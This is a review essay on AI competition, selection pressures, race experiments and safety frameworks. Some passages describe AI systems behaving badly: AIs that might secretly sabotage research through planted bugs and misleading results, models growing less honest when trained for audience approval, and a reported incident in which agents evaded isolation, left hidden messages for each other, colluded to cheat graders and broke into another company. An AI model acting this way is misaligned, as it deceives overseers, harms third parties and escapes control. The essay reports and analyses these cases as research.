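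The law also affects which agents spread. Suppose breaking a rule earns a firm an extra $1 million a year and carries a 10 percent chance of a fine. A $5 million fine costs the firm $500,000 a year on average, so the lawbreaking agent spreads, but a $20 million fine costs it $2 million on average, so the honest agent spreads instead. Hendrycks also concedes that coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent selection by ending the competition that drives it.

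Market prices may restrain AI systems too. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models AI agents that divide a firm's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorized task, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. Each agent values the firm's profit and its own score on the unauthorized task. If agents throughout the economy divert more capacity, firms need fewer workers and wages fall. An extra unit of useful work by AI then brings in more profit, so each agent has a reason to divert less.

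A shared danger weakens this effect. In Pinter's model, diversion raises the chance of a loss that hits the whole economy. A 10 percent chance of losing half of all output cuts expected profits by 5 percent but leaves the agents' test scores unchanged, so useful work becomes less attractive to them. If that shift is strong enough, the economy can settle at either a low or a high level of diversion.

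Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values and, using them, found a single equilibrium with fairly little diversion. Those values are no better than guesses, and they come from the kind of system whose reliability is in question. Pinter's model suggests that prices can affect what a given AI does, but it can't show which kinds of AI will spread because it keeps the agents' goals fixed.

### Competition between countries

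Selection can also work on whole societies. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind argued that military and economic competition forces societies to adopt new technology. A group can ignore a technology as long as nobody else gains an advantage from it. Once somebody does, the rest must adopt it or lose resources to those who have.

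Dafoe describes several layers of selection. People can build almost anything on a small scale, but an invention needs money to spread, so it has to survive economic competition. A society that relies on it also has to survive its neighbors. Leaders often act before these pressures test them directly. A government can imagine losing a war and reform before it has to fight, much as aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel instead of crashing planes.

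His main case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for more than two centuries. By his account, they brought the country's gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, until Japan had lost the skill. In 1853, the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon and demanded trade. After about fifteen years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

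The case supports both sides. A government got rid of a technology its people had already mastered, and the ban lasted for generations. But it could do this only because it controlled all the gunsmiths and the sea kept rivals away. Other countries went on improving their guns, so gun technology as a whole never went backward. No government has that kind of control over AI researchers worldwide, and distance offers little protection from a rival's software.

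Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue more broadly that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of new technology, because they want to avoid attack or coercion. Most countries rely on technology from abroad, so this is better evidence of how fast technology spreads than of how fast the frontier advances.

The main criticism comes from social constructivists, scholars who study in detail how people developed particular technologies. They find that people had rival visions, hit dead ends and made choices, and that no outside force dictated the result. Some critics add that if people talk about advanced AI as inevitable, citizens lose the chance to ask for something else.

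Dafoe replies that what researchers find depends on the scale at which they look. Someone who studies ripples will credit the wind and thrown stones, and may dismiss a colleague who says the moon raises the tides. Wars are also rare enough that a close study of any one decision will usually miss them. But he concedes that military competition has declined a lot in modern times, which should leave societies more room to choose. His theory is therefore more convincing for technologies that bring a clear military or economic advantage than for technology in general.

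### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described how these pressures could act on the economy, culture and government at once, with changes in each making changes in the others easier. They called the result gradual disempowerment and argued that AI could permanently deprive humanity of its influence without a sudden jump in capability or an AI that tries to seize power. Institutions have served people partly because they needed people. If AI does the work, employers no longer need workers, and governments have less reason to care about citizens whose labor has lost its value. AI could also produce most of what people read and watch, and persuade them that handing over more decisions is good.

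*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that people will probably compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI agents that work alone. At that stage, the pressure to delegate would come from other people who had already done so.

Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, gave the most detailed criticism in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025). He argued that people might lose their wages, but some would still own the companies, chips and land, and AI could invest their money for them. Governments could also tax any wages that AI systems earned. Power would probably end up with a small group of people, which is alarming but wouldn't leave all of humanity without influence.

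Davidson also asked how the process could disempower the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies. They number in the dozens, they would have truthful AI advisers if alignment had succeeded, and they deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. He guessed that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

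Kulveit replied that formal ownership doesn't guarantee control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say in how they do it or where the money goes. Kulveit thought an AI that works for an institution would likewise serve the institution's interests, not necessarily those of the person in charge. Another commenter objected to the comparison because English kings gave up their power after rebellions, and one was beheaded, so the loss of power was obvious at the time.

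One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested a different route, in which a leader might agree to let an AI take over after a hundred years in exchange for wealth and power until then. Leaders who turned down such deals would fall behind those who accepted, even if they cared more about the distant future. It is uncertain whether all leaders would accept because, as in any race, that depends on factors such as how well they can observe each other and how much they expect to lose.

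Davidson found one version more convincing than he had expected. About twenty leading AI companies sell systems that are slightly misaligned but don't seek power, and users gain a large competitive advantage. People come to believe that it's fine for AI to pursue its own ends sometimes, because this justifies what they already do. Those who object use AI less and start fewer companies, so their influence shrinks. The growth example works the same way, but with automation policies instead of beliefs. Davidson doubts that such mild misalignment would last, because people could have millions of AI systems work on correcting it.

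### Would AI systems refuse to build their successors?

These arguments assume that AI systems will help make better ones if their owners ask. Salib (2024) questions this assumption in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. He argues that if people have reason to fear an AI more capable than themselves, then an AI that could build one more capable than itself has reason to fear it too.

In his example, an AI that makes paper clips by bending metal trains a more capable successor and rewards it for making paper clips. The successor might discover that casting them works better, and come to value casting for its own sake. It would then compete with the first AI for metal and could destroy that AI. Copying the original instructions wouldn't solve this, because an AI may learn goals in training that differ from the ones its makers wrote down. The first AI would find its real goals as hard to read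 and pass on as human researchers do.

Whether an AI holds back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognizing the danger, improving AI, and aligning the improved version with its own goals. Salib thinks AI will gain them in that order, because most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AI is roughly as capable as people, at least if the decision is up to the AI systems.

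Gans (2018) had reached a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. In the model's economy, anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. An AI that wants paper clips starts with no power, and it could switch on a second AI that specializes in gaining power. But the second AI would be stronger, and would use the first one's resources to gain still more power. If the first AI had enough metal for 100 paper clips, it would end up making none, so it leaves the second AI switched off.

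Gans's result is narrower than his title suggests. His AI still switches on other AIs that specialize in research, because they can't take anything from it. Technical capability could therefore keep rising, and only the accumulation of power would stop. The result also assumes that an AI can improve only by using separate AIs with their own goals, and that gaining power requires an AI built for that purpose. Gans acknowledges that the danger would return if an AI could improve itself and keep its original goals.

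AI systems have recently shown little sign of reluctance to help improve AI. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and Amodei credits AI's growing skill at building AI with much of the speedup in 2026. Salib's argument excludes AI tools that have no model of their own goals and that people use to improve AI, so this evidence doesn't refute it. But the evidence does suggest that competition can ratchet up capabilities considerably through such tools.

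Competition among developers would make an AI's open refusal to design its successor much less effective. Suppose ten developers each have an AI capable of this, and each AI has a 90 percent chance of refusing. If those chances are independent, all ten refuse only 35 percent of the time. Otherwise, at least one developer moves ahead and the rest have to respond. Systems with similar training might refuse together more often than this, but developers can also retrain or replace a model that won't help. Developers that accept refusals would fall behind, so competition would select against visible reluctance. Salib also accepts that people might push AI beyond human level without the AI's help.

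He sees a possible way around this in cooperation between AI systems. They may cooperate more easily than people do, because they could show each other their code, and exact copies could predict each other's choices. The first few systems able to improve AI might agree to hold back and then secretly obstruct human researchers by spoiling data, planting bugs or producing misleading results. Competition wouldn't easily weed out these systems, because developers wouldn't know which ones to replace. The sabotage might slow the race, but only because people had already lost control of their research.

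## Does rivalry in fact make developers faster and less careful?

The models of racing assume that competitors speed up and take more risks because of their rivals. Researchers have begun to test this by having people and AI systems play small artificial races, and the AI industry's releases, spending and progress since 2022 provide further evidence. Competitors respond to each other in both settings, but neither allows a comparison between developers with rivals and similar developers without any, which is needed to answer the question.

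### People in an artificial race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to play a technology company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move of 1 step forward and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

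Players also earn a small number of points in each round. If both move safely, each earns 1 point, and if both move unsafely, each earns 2. If only one moves unsafely, that player earns 2.4 and the other 0.6. At the end, a player who has won or tied may suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback is the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A player who loses the race faces no setback and keeps the points from the rounds.

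A nine-round race shows how strong the temptation to move unsafely is. If both players always move safely, each finishes with 59 points, 9 from the rounds and 50 from the prize. If one player makes a single unsafe move, that player finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, one unsafe move in nine brings only a 10 percent chance of a setback, so that player expects 99 points and the other expects 8.6. But if both move unsafely in every round, each expects 6.8. With a maximum risk of 10 percent, the game isn't much of a trap, because two players who always move unsafely expect 61 points each, slightly more than two who always move safely.

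The main analysis covers 338 participants. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected people's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how they played. But people chose unsafe moves about 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played.

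People did take more risks when the maximum was only 10 percent, moving unsafely 64 percent of the time. However, the researchers added that group later, and about 69 percent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the group with a 60 percent maximum. The difference in play might therefore have more than one cause.

After the predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to move unsafely if their rival's previous move had been unsafe. In the fullest model, an unsafe move by the rival had a coefficient of 0.607 (p = 0.002, where p is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect). A player who would otherwise move unsafely half the time would do so about 65 percent of the time after a rival's unsafe move. The coefficient for each step of lead was −0.296 (p = 0.048), so being one step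 behind would raise the same player's rate from 50 to 57 percent.

The effect of falling behind is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The coefficient of −0.296 applies when both players moved safely in the previous round. For a player who had just moved unsafely against a safe rival, it becomes +0.17, so being ahead went with slightly more risk-taking. When the researchers left such interaction terms out of the model, being ahead made little difference.

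Searching data for patterns turns up some by chance, so a p-value of 0.048 is weak evidence. The link with the rival's last move is better supported, but it also shrinks in the type of regression that the researchers had registered in advance, where the coefficient is 0.282 for the rival's move (p = 0.057) and −0.286 for a step of lead (p = 0.064). That regression allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, so part of the 0.607 may reflect differences between pairs rather than reactions within them.

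Nobody in the experiment played alone for the same prize, so it can suggest how people react to a rival's actions, but it can't show whether having a rival made them less careful. Fernández Domingos and Han review older contest experiments that come closer to testing this. People in them often took greater risks when this improved their standing relative to others, when they were unlikely to win, or when the winner took most of the reward. The size of the effect depended on the rules and on whether people had won or lost before. Few of those contests resembled a technology race, where taking risks also speeds up progress.

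### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) put seven language models into the same two-player race. The table shows how often they moved unsafely in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

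GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but nothing in the game predicted its choices well, whereas the best predictor of people's choices was their rival's last move. The stated risk affected some models' choices far more than it affected people's. Claude Opus 5 moved unsafely almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. Gemini 3 Flash's rate of unsafe moves fell from 100 percent to 54 percent over the same range, while GPT-5-nano's stayed between 12 and 15 percent whatever the risk.

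People also varied more in how they played. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns. The human players showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two. If many companies handed their decisions to the same model, their industry might therefore behave more uniformly than one run by people, and it could be more cautious or more reckless depending on the model.

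Instructions had a larger effect than anything that happened in the race. Models moved unsafely 50 to 98 percentage points more often when the company's executive was described as very willing to take risks than when the executive was described as very cautious. A company that used such a model could thus choose much of its attitude to risk in advance.

The races with three to five players used only two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano moved unsafely 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano did so 84 to 87 percent of the time at all three group sizes. These figures don't isolate the effect of extra rivals, because adding players also changed the payoffs in each round and the length of the instructions.

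Without special instructions, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, moving unsafely 33 percent of the time in last place and 20 percent in the lead. With instructions that favored risk, the order reversed, to 50 percent in last place and 63 percent in the lead. Pham and colleagues suspect this happened because unsafe moves are faster, so players who make many of them tend to be in front. For the same reason, it is hard to tell how position affected risk-taking in the human races.

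It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. When the researchers tested one other model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in detail, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. In one pilot, its moves seemed to depend on which of two letters stood for the safe option. The races therefore show how these models respond to a particular set of instructions, and may be a poor guide to how they would help run a real company.

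### Models that learn to win an audience

Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University tested whether success in a market can make an AI system less honest. The title of their paper, *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), refers to Alexander's essay. They trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about the news.

El and Zou had a model write two versions of a text for each product, candidate or news story. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated twenty people, who each chose the version they preferred. El and Zou trained the first model on the majority's choice. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the reasons the audience gave. They then used GPT-4o to check the trained models' writing for false or harmful statements.

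The table shows the results of the second method. Each trained model competed against the same model before training, so winning 50 percent of contests would mean no improvement.

| Task | Model | Contests won | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
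| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False content rose in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. For example, one pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention, and a post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 instead of 78.

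El and Zou summarize their results as percentage increases, which look more dramatic than the changes in percentage points. They report 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist language in elections, and 188.6 percent more disinformation on social media. The last figure is Qwen's rise from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts, or about three more false posts in every hundred. Their summary also pairs some of these increases with gains from other training runs. For example, it lists the 22.3 percent increase in disinformation with a 4.9-point gain in votes, but that gain came from Llama, while the disinformation came from a version of Qwen that gained only 2.4 points.

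The results depend partly on the simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education and income instead of by short biographies. False sales claims and populist language rose again, by 18 and 19 percent on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behavior on social media fell by about 6 percent.

A test with real people supports part of the finding. They compared pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent, almost exactly its success rate with the simulated buyers. But they judged only the text and never received the product. Real customers can return a watch case falsely described as silicone, leave a bad review and buy elsewhere next time, which would make lying less profitable.

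The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of rivalry from those of wanting to sell more. Both pitches in each training contest came from the same model, and a company with no competitors could train its model the same way to attract more customers. The results show that optimizing for an audience's approval can erode honesty. Rivalry matters to the extent that it pushes companies to optimize harder, and El and Zou didn't test whether it does.

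### How AI companies have responded to each other

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google announced a competitor, Bard, on February 6, 2023, and Microsoft presented a chatbot for its search engine the next day. Google already had the technology. It had shown a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not turned it into a public product. ChatGPT therefore seems to have affected the timing of Google's chatbot release more than Google's ability to build one.

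In January 2025, Sam Altman responded to the Chinese developer DeepSeek's release of its R1 model by announcing that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. This is good evidence that rivalry can speed up releases, and a release gives other developers something new to match. But a company can bring forward only what it has nearly finished, so an earlier release date doesn't mean that its research advanced faster.

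The time between releases is harder to interpret. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5. Pressure from OpenAI and Google might explain the short gap, but so might a quicker way to improve models, which would lead a company to release them more often even without competitors.

Investment responded more slowly than product launches. Capital spending at Alphabet, Google's parent company, barely rose in the first year after ChatGPT's release, from about $31 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2023. It then grew to about $53 billion in 2024 and $91 billion in 2025. Chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors in July 2024 that spending too little on AI was a much greater risk than spending too much. That view could come from fear of losing customers to a rival, or from expecting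 an enormous new market and wanting enough computers to serve it.

Rivalry has a more visible effect on what companies disclose. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Such secrecy may slow the company's rivals, but it also leaves outsiders with less evidence about how fast the technology is advancing.

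### How fast capability is rising

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI systems. For each system, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time people need. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the system will succeed half the time.

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean the system works for two hours or can do every job that takes a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between one and a half and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, and the people METR timed were new to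 them, so an employee who knew the project would often be faster.

Horizons have grown quickly for years, and the growth has sped up. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. ryan_greenblatt (2025) gave shorter doubling times for 2024 and early 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

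| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Estimate of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The best public model had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment and colleagues report that by November 2026, public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

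The rate of growth is more reliable than the horizons themselves. Cotra notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 came with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate is uncertain partly because few people have completed very long tasks. When METR (2026) updated its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it relied on estimates for the rest.

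*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that plausible errors in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If all horizons are too long by the same factor, the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same, and so does the doubling time. The trend could still be wrong if the error grew with the length of the task, for example because METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data.

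A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This can't explain the recent speedup, because the best models' horizons had already passed 30 minutes by March 2025.

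### Why the trend doesn't measure the effect of rivalry

A doubling time of 3.6 months amounts to 3.3 doublings a year. The measured trend alone is not enough to work out how much of this comes from rivalry, because that depends on how fast a developer without rivals would have advanced. If it would have doubled its horizon every seven months, rivalry would account for about half of the annual doublings. If it would have taken four months, rivalry would account for a tenth, and if it would have taken three, rivalry would be slowing progress down.

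Comparing the years before and after ChatGPT doesn't solve the problem. Horizons were already growing fast before 2022, and growth in 2024 was only a little faster than the long-run rate. The large increase came in 2025 and 2026, more than two years after ChatGPT. A race might take that long to affect horizons, since companies need time to build data centers, but many other things changed in those years too. Companies were also rivals before ChatGPT. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in 2018 that they were competing for AI researchers.

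Another possible cause is a change in training methods. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, links the recent speedup to companies' growing use of computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from the results. This use can grow very fast only while it is a small part of the budget, so the analysis predicted slower progress in 2026 or 2027. It estimated tenfold growth a year, and the November doubling time of 3.6 months is the same rate, so progress had not slowed by then.

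AI's own contribution to research is another possible cause of faster progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's findings at Anthropic. Capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the speedup probably comes from AI doing AI research, and the rest from everything else, including extra chips and staff.

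These explanations are compatible with rivalry, which may be the reason companies spend so much on reinforcement learning or hand so much research to AI. If so, subtracting the contributions of new methods and AI research from the total would hide some of rivalry's effect. But attributing those contributions entirely to rivalry would overstate its effect, since a developer with no competitors would also want cheaper and faster research.

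A developer with no rivals would still have strong reasons to advance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a better model costs $10 billion and would bring in $8 billion in extra profit. The developer wouldn't train it. But it would go ahead if better algorithms and chips cut the cost to $5 billion, or if it came to expect $12 billion in profit at the old cost. Costs have fallen steeply and expectations have risen, so spending would probably have grown a great deal even without a race.

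Rivalry can also slow progress at the frontier by dividing up chips and researchers. In Gan's model, a developer has to quadruple the computing power it uses for research to double its pace. If three developers each have a third of the chips and share nothing, each advances at about 58 percent of the pace that one developer with all the chips could reach. Competition would have to triple the total computing power to make up for the split. Dividing up researchers also slows progress, because they may spend months rediscovering what a competitor keeps secret.

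The loss is smaller if developers learn from each other or try different approaches. If three teams each pursue a separate idea with a 30 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66 percent. One large developer could also fund all three ideas, but its managers might back only their favorite.

### Competition and innovation in other industries

Economists have studied this question in other industries and found that competition can speed up innovation or slow it down. Fernández Domingos and Han note that, in classic models of patent races, competition can speed up innovation and lead companies to move early. Later work found an "inverted-U" relation, in which innovation is highest at a moderate level of competition and lower when competition is very weak or very strong.

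The best-known version comes from Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*. In their explanation, how much a company gains by innovating depends on whether it is level with its rival or behind. The table gives an example with invented profits for an industry of two companies.

| | Weak competition | Strong competition |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of each company when level | 40 | 5 |
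| Profit of a leader | 60 | 60 |
| Profit of a laggard | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from pulling ahead when level | 20 | 55 |
| Gain from catching up when behind | 40 | 5 |

Strong competition gives evenly matched companies more reason to innovate, because price wars leave them little profit until one gets ahead. It gives a company that is behind less reason to innovate, because catching up only brings it into a price war.

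When competition is weak, evenly matched companies seldom try to break away, so most industries stay evenly matched and more competition speeds up innovation. When competition is already strong, one company soon pulls ahead. Many industries then consist of a leader and a discouraged laggard, and further competition slows innovation. Aghion and colleagues found this inverted-U pattern in the patents of British companies between 1973 and 1994.

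The leading AI developers are close together, and the theory predicts that rivalry between close competitors speeds up progress. Its prediction for laggards is less certain in AI, because copying makes it cheaper to catch up than in many older industries, and investors may reward a company for reaching the frontier long before it makes a profit there. A laggard could therefore have good reason to keep going even when prices are low.

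The inverted-U pattern also concerns how much companies innovate, and patents don't show how carefully they did it. Most of the evidence on carefulness comes from experiments like the race for £2.

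## How do gaps in oversight build up from one round to the next?

A race can leave people with less control over a technology even if no developer becomes more careless, because capability may grow faster than oversight. Oversight has four parts. Testing means finding out what a system can do and tends to do before people rely on it. Understanding means knowing why it behaves that way. Monitoring means watching it while it works, and enforcement means making developers act on what testers and monitors find. Weakness in one part can limit what the others achieve. For example, if testers find 80 percent of serious faults but developers fix only half of those, 60 percent remain.

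Differences in speed add up quickly. Suppose capability doubles every 4 months and testing capacity every 8.

| Months | Capability | Testing capacity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 24 | 64 | 8 | 8 |

After two years, each unit of testing has to cover eight times as much capability as at the start. Doubling the testing budget at that point would cut the ratio to 4, but eight months later it would be back at 8. A lasting improvement requires changing the growth rates. If capability had doubled every 6 months instead, the ratio after two years would be 2.

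The figure for capability is close to METR's estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months, but the figure for testing is invented because testing capacity has no standard measure. Testing also may not need to grow in proportion to capability. If a system that is 64 times as capable needs only 8 times as much testing, oversight has kept up.

### Slow laws and short tests

Governments act more slowly than AI developers. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes all day to say hello. In four years, AI went from struggling to write a single line of code to writing most of the software at leading AI companies, while Congress can take several years to pass a law. If capability doubles every four months, a law that takes three years to pass will apply to systems 512 times as capable as those its drafters first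 considered.

Amodei writes that earlier rules, made in 2023 or 2024, might have missed the most important dangers because nobody yet knew exactly what form the dangers would take. This is the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Rapid progress makes the dilemma worse by shortening the time between recognizing a danger and having to deal with it.

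Developers can move faster than governments, but they may also cut their own tests short. When OpenAI updated its safety framework in April 2025, the technology news site The Decoder mentioned reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Those reports concern one company, and shorter reviews aren't necessarily weaker, because OpenAI's framework also relied on automated tests.

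Automation can make up for lost testing time with some faults but not others. Suppose a dangerous behavior appears on average once in 1,000 hours of use. Testers who run the system for 2,000 hours have an 86 percent chance of seeing it, while those who run it for 200 hours have an 18 percent chance. Running ten copies side by side for 200 hours each brings the chance back to 86 percent. But extra copies don't help with behavior that takes weeks to develop, or that nobody has thought to look for.

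Faster progress also means that a company in a race falls further behind while it tests its model. Suppose a developer reaches the frontier and then tests its model for two months before release. If the frontier doubles every seven months, as METR's time horizons did until early 2025, the model is 18 percent below the frontier at release. If the frontier doubles every 3.6 months, the model is 32 percent below. A developer loses no ground if its rivals test for just as long, so the pressure to shorten testing falls on developers that want to test longer than their rivals.

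### Safety promises that depend on rivals

AI companies have committed in advance to safeguards they will use as their models become more dangerous. Some of these commitments now depend on what competitors do. In the April 2025 update of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

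The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Suppose a rival's release has raised the yearly chance of severe harm from 1 percent to 10 percent. Another developer whose looser safeguards would add half a percentage point could call that increase small compared with 10 percent, although it would have been large compared with 1 percent. If five developers in turn reason this way, together they add 2.5 percentage points.

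In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 announcement in *Path to Astra*, which is about a model that had reached the framework's critical level for cybersecurity.

Anthropic has changed its promises more fundamentally. Under a 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place. In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and wrote that it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, keeps this division.

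Anthropic's stated reason for loosening its promise describes a multipolar trap without using the term. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it was responding to what it expected rivals to do. It also made separate commitments that apply if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are following the recommendations, which is how a cautious player behaves in a stag hunt.

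This reasoning fits Polborn's model better than Gan's. In Polborn's model, a stricter developer protects nobody, while in Gan's, one developer's restraint still achieves about a quarter of the safety gain from a common rule.

Parts of the new policy are stricter. Anthropic must now publish reports on the risks of its models, with some redactions, and aims to have credible outsiders review them. It also publishes safety goals for itself, though it describes these as "not hard commitments". The policy now relies less on stopping at a fixed threshold and more on giving outsiders the information they need to object.

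### What outsiders couldn't see at OpenAI

Outsiders can only test models they can use, and companies run their newest models internally first. In July 2026, AI agents (AI that carries out a task by taking many steps on its own) at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

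OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit weaknesses in software. It had tried to cut them off from the internet and from each other, but they left messages in a shared service that supplied their software. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, so they worked together on ways to cheat the automatic grader and attacked Hugging Face in search of clues. The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

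| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first note for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| July 4–5 | Agent activity causes an outage, and security staff step in |
| July 8 | Agents rebuild the message board as tests resume |
| July 11–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to uncover the activity |
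| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

Sixty-eight days passed between the first note and the alert. OpenAI might have shortened that time without better technology. It already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but did not run them on these tests. It found that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The company had also protected its products better than its experiments. In later experiments, agents were in some cases 100 or more times less likely to attack computer infrastructure when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT.

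Closing that gap in coverage may not be enough, because frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026.

Outside investigators learned a great deal about the incident, but OpenAI limited what they could examine and publish. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at the company. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, notes in a summary with the same title that the agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to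 fix them.

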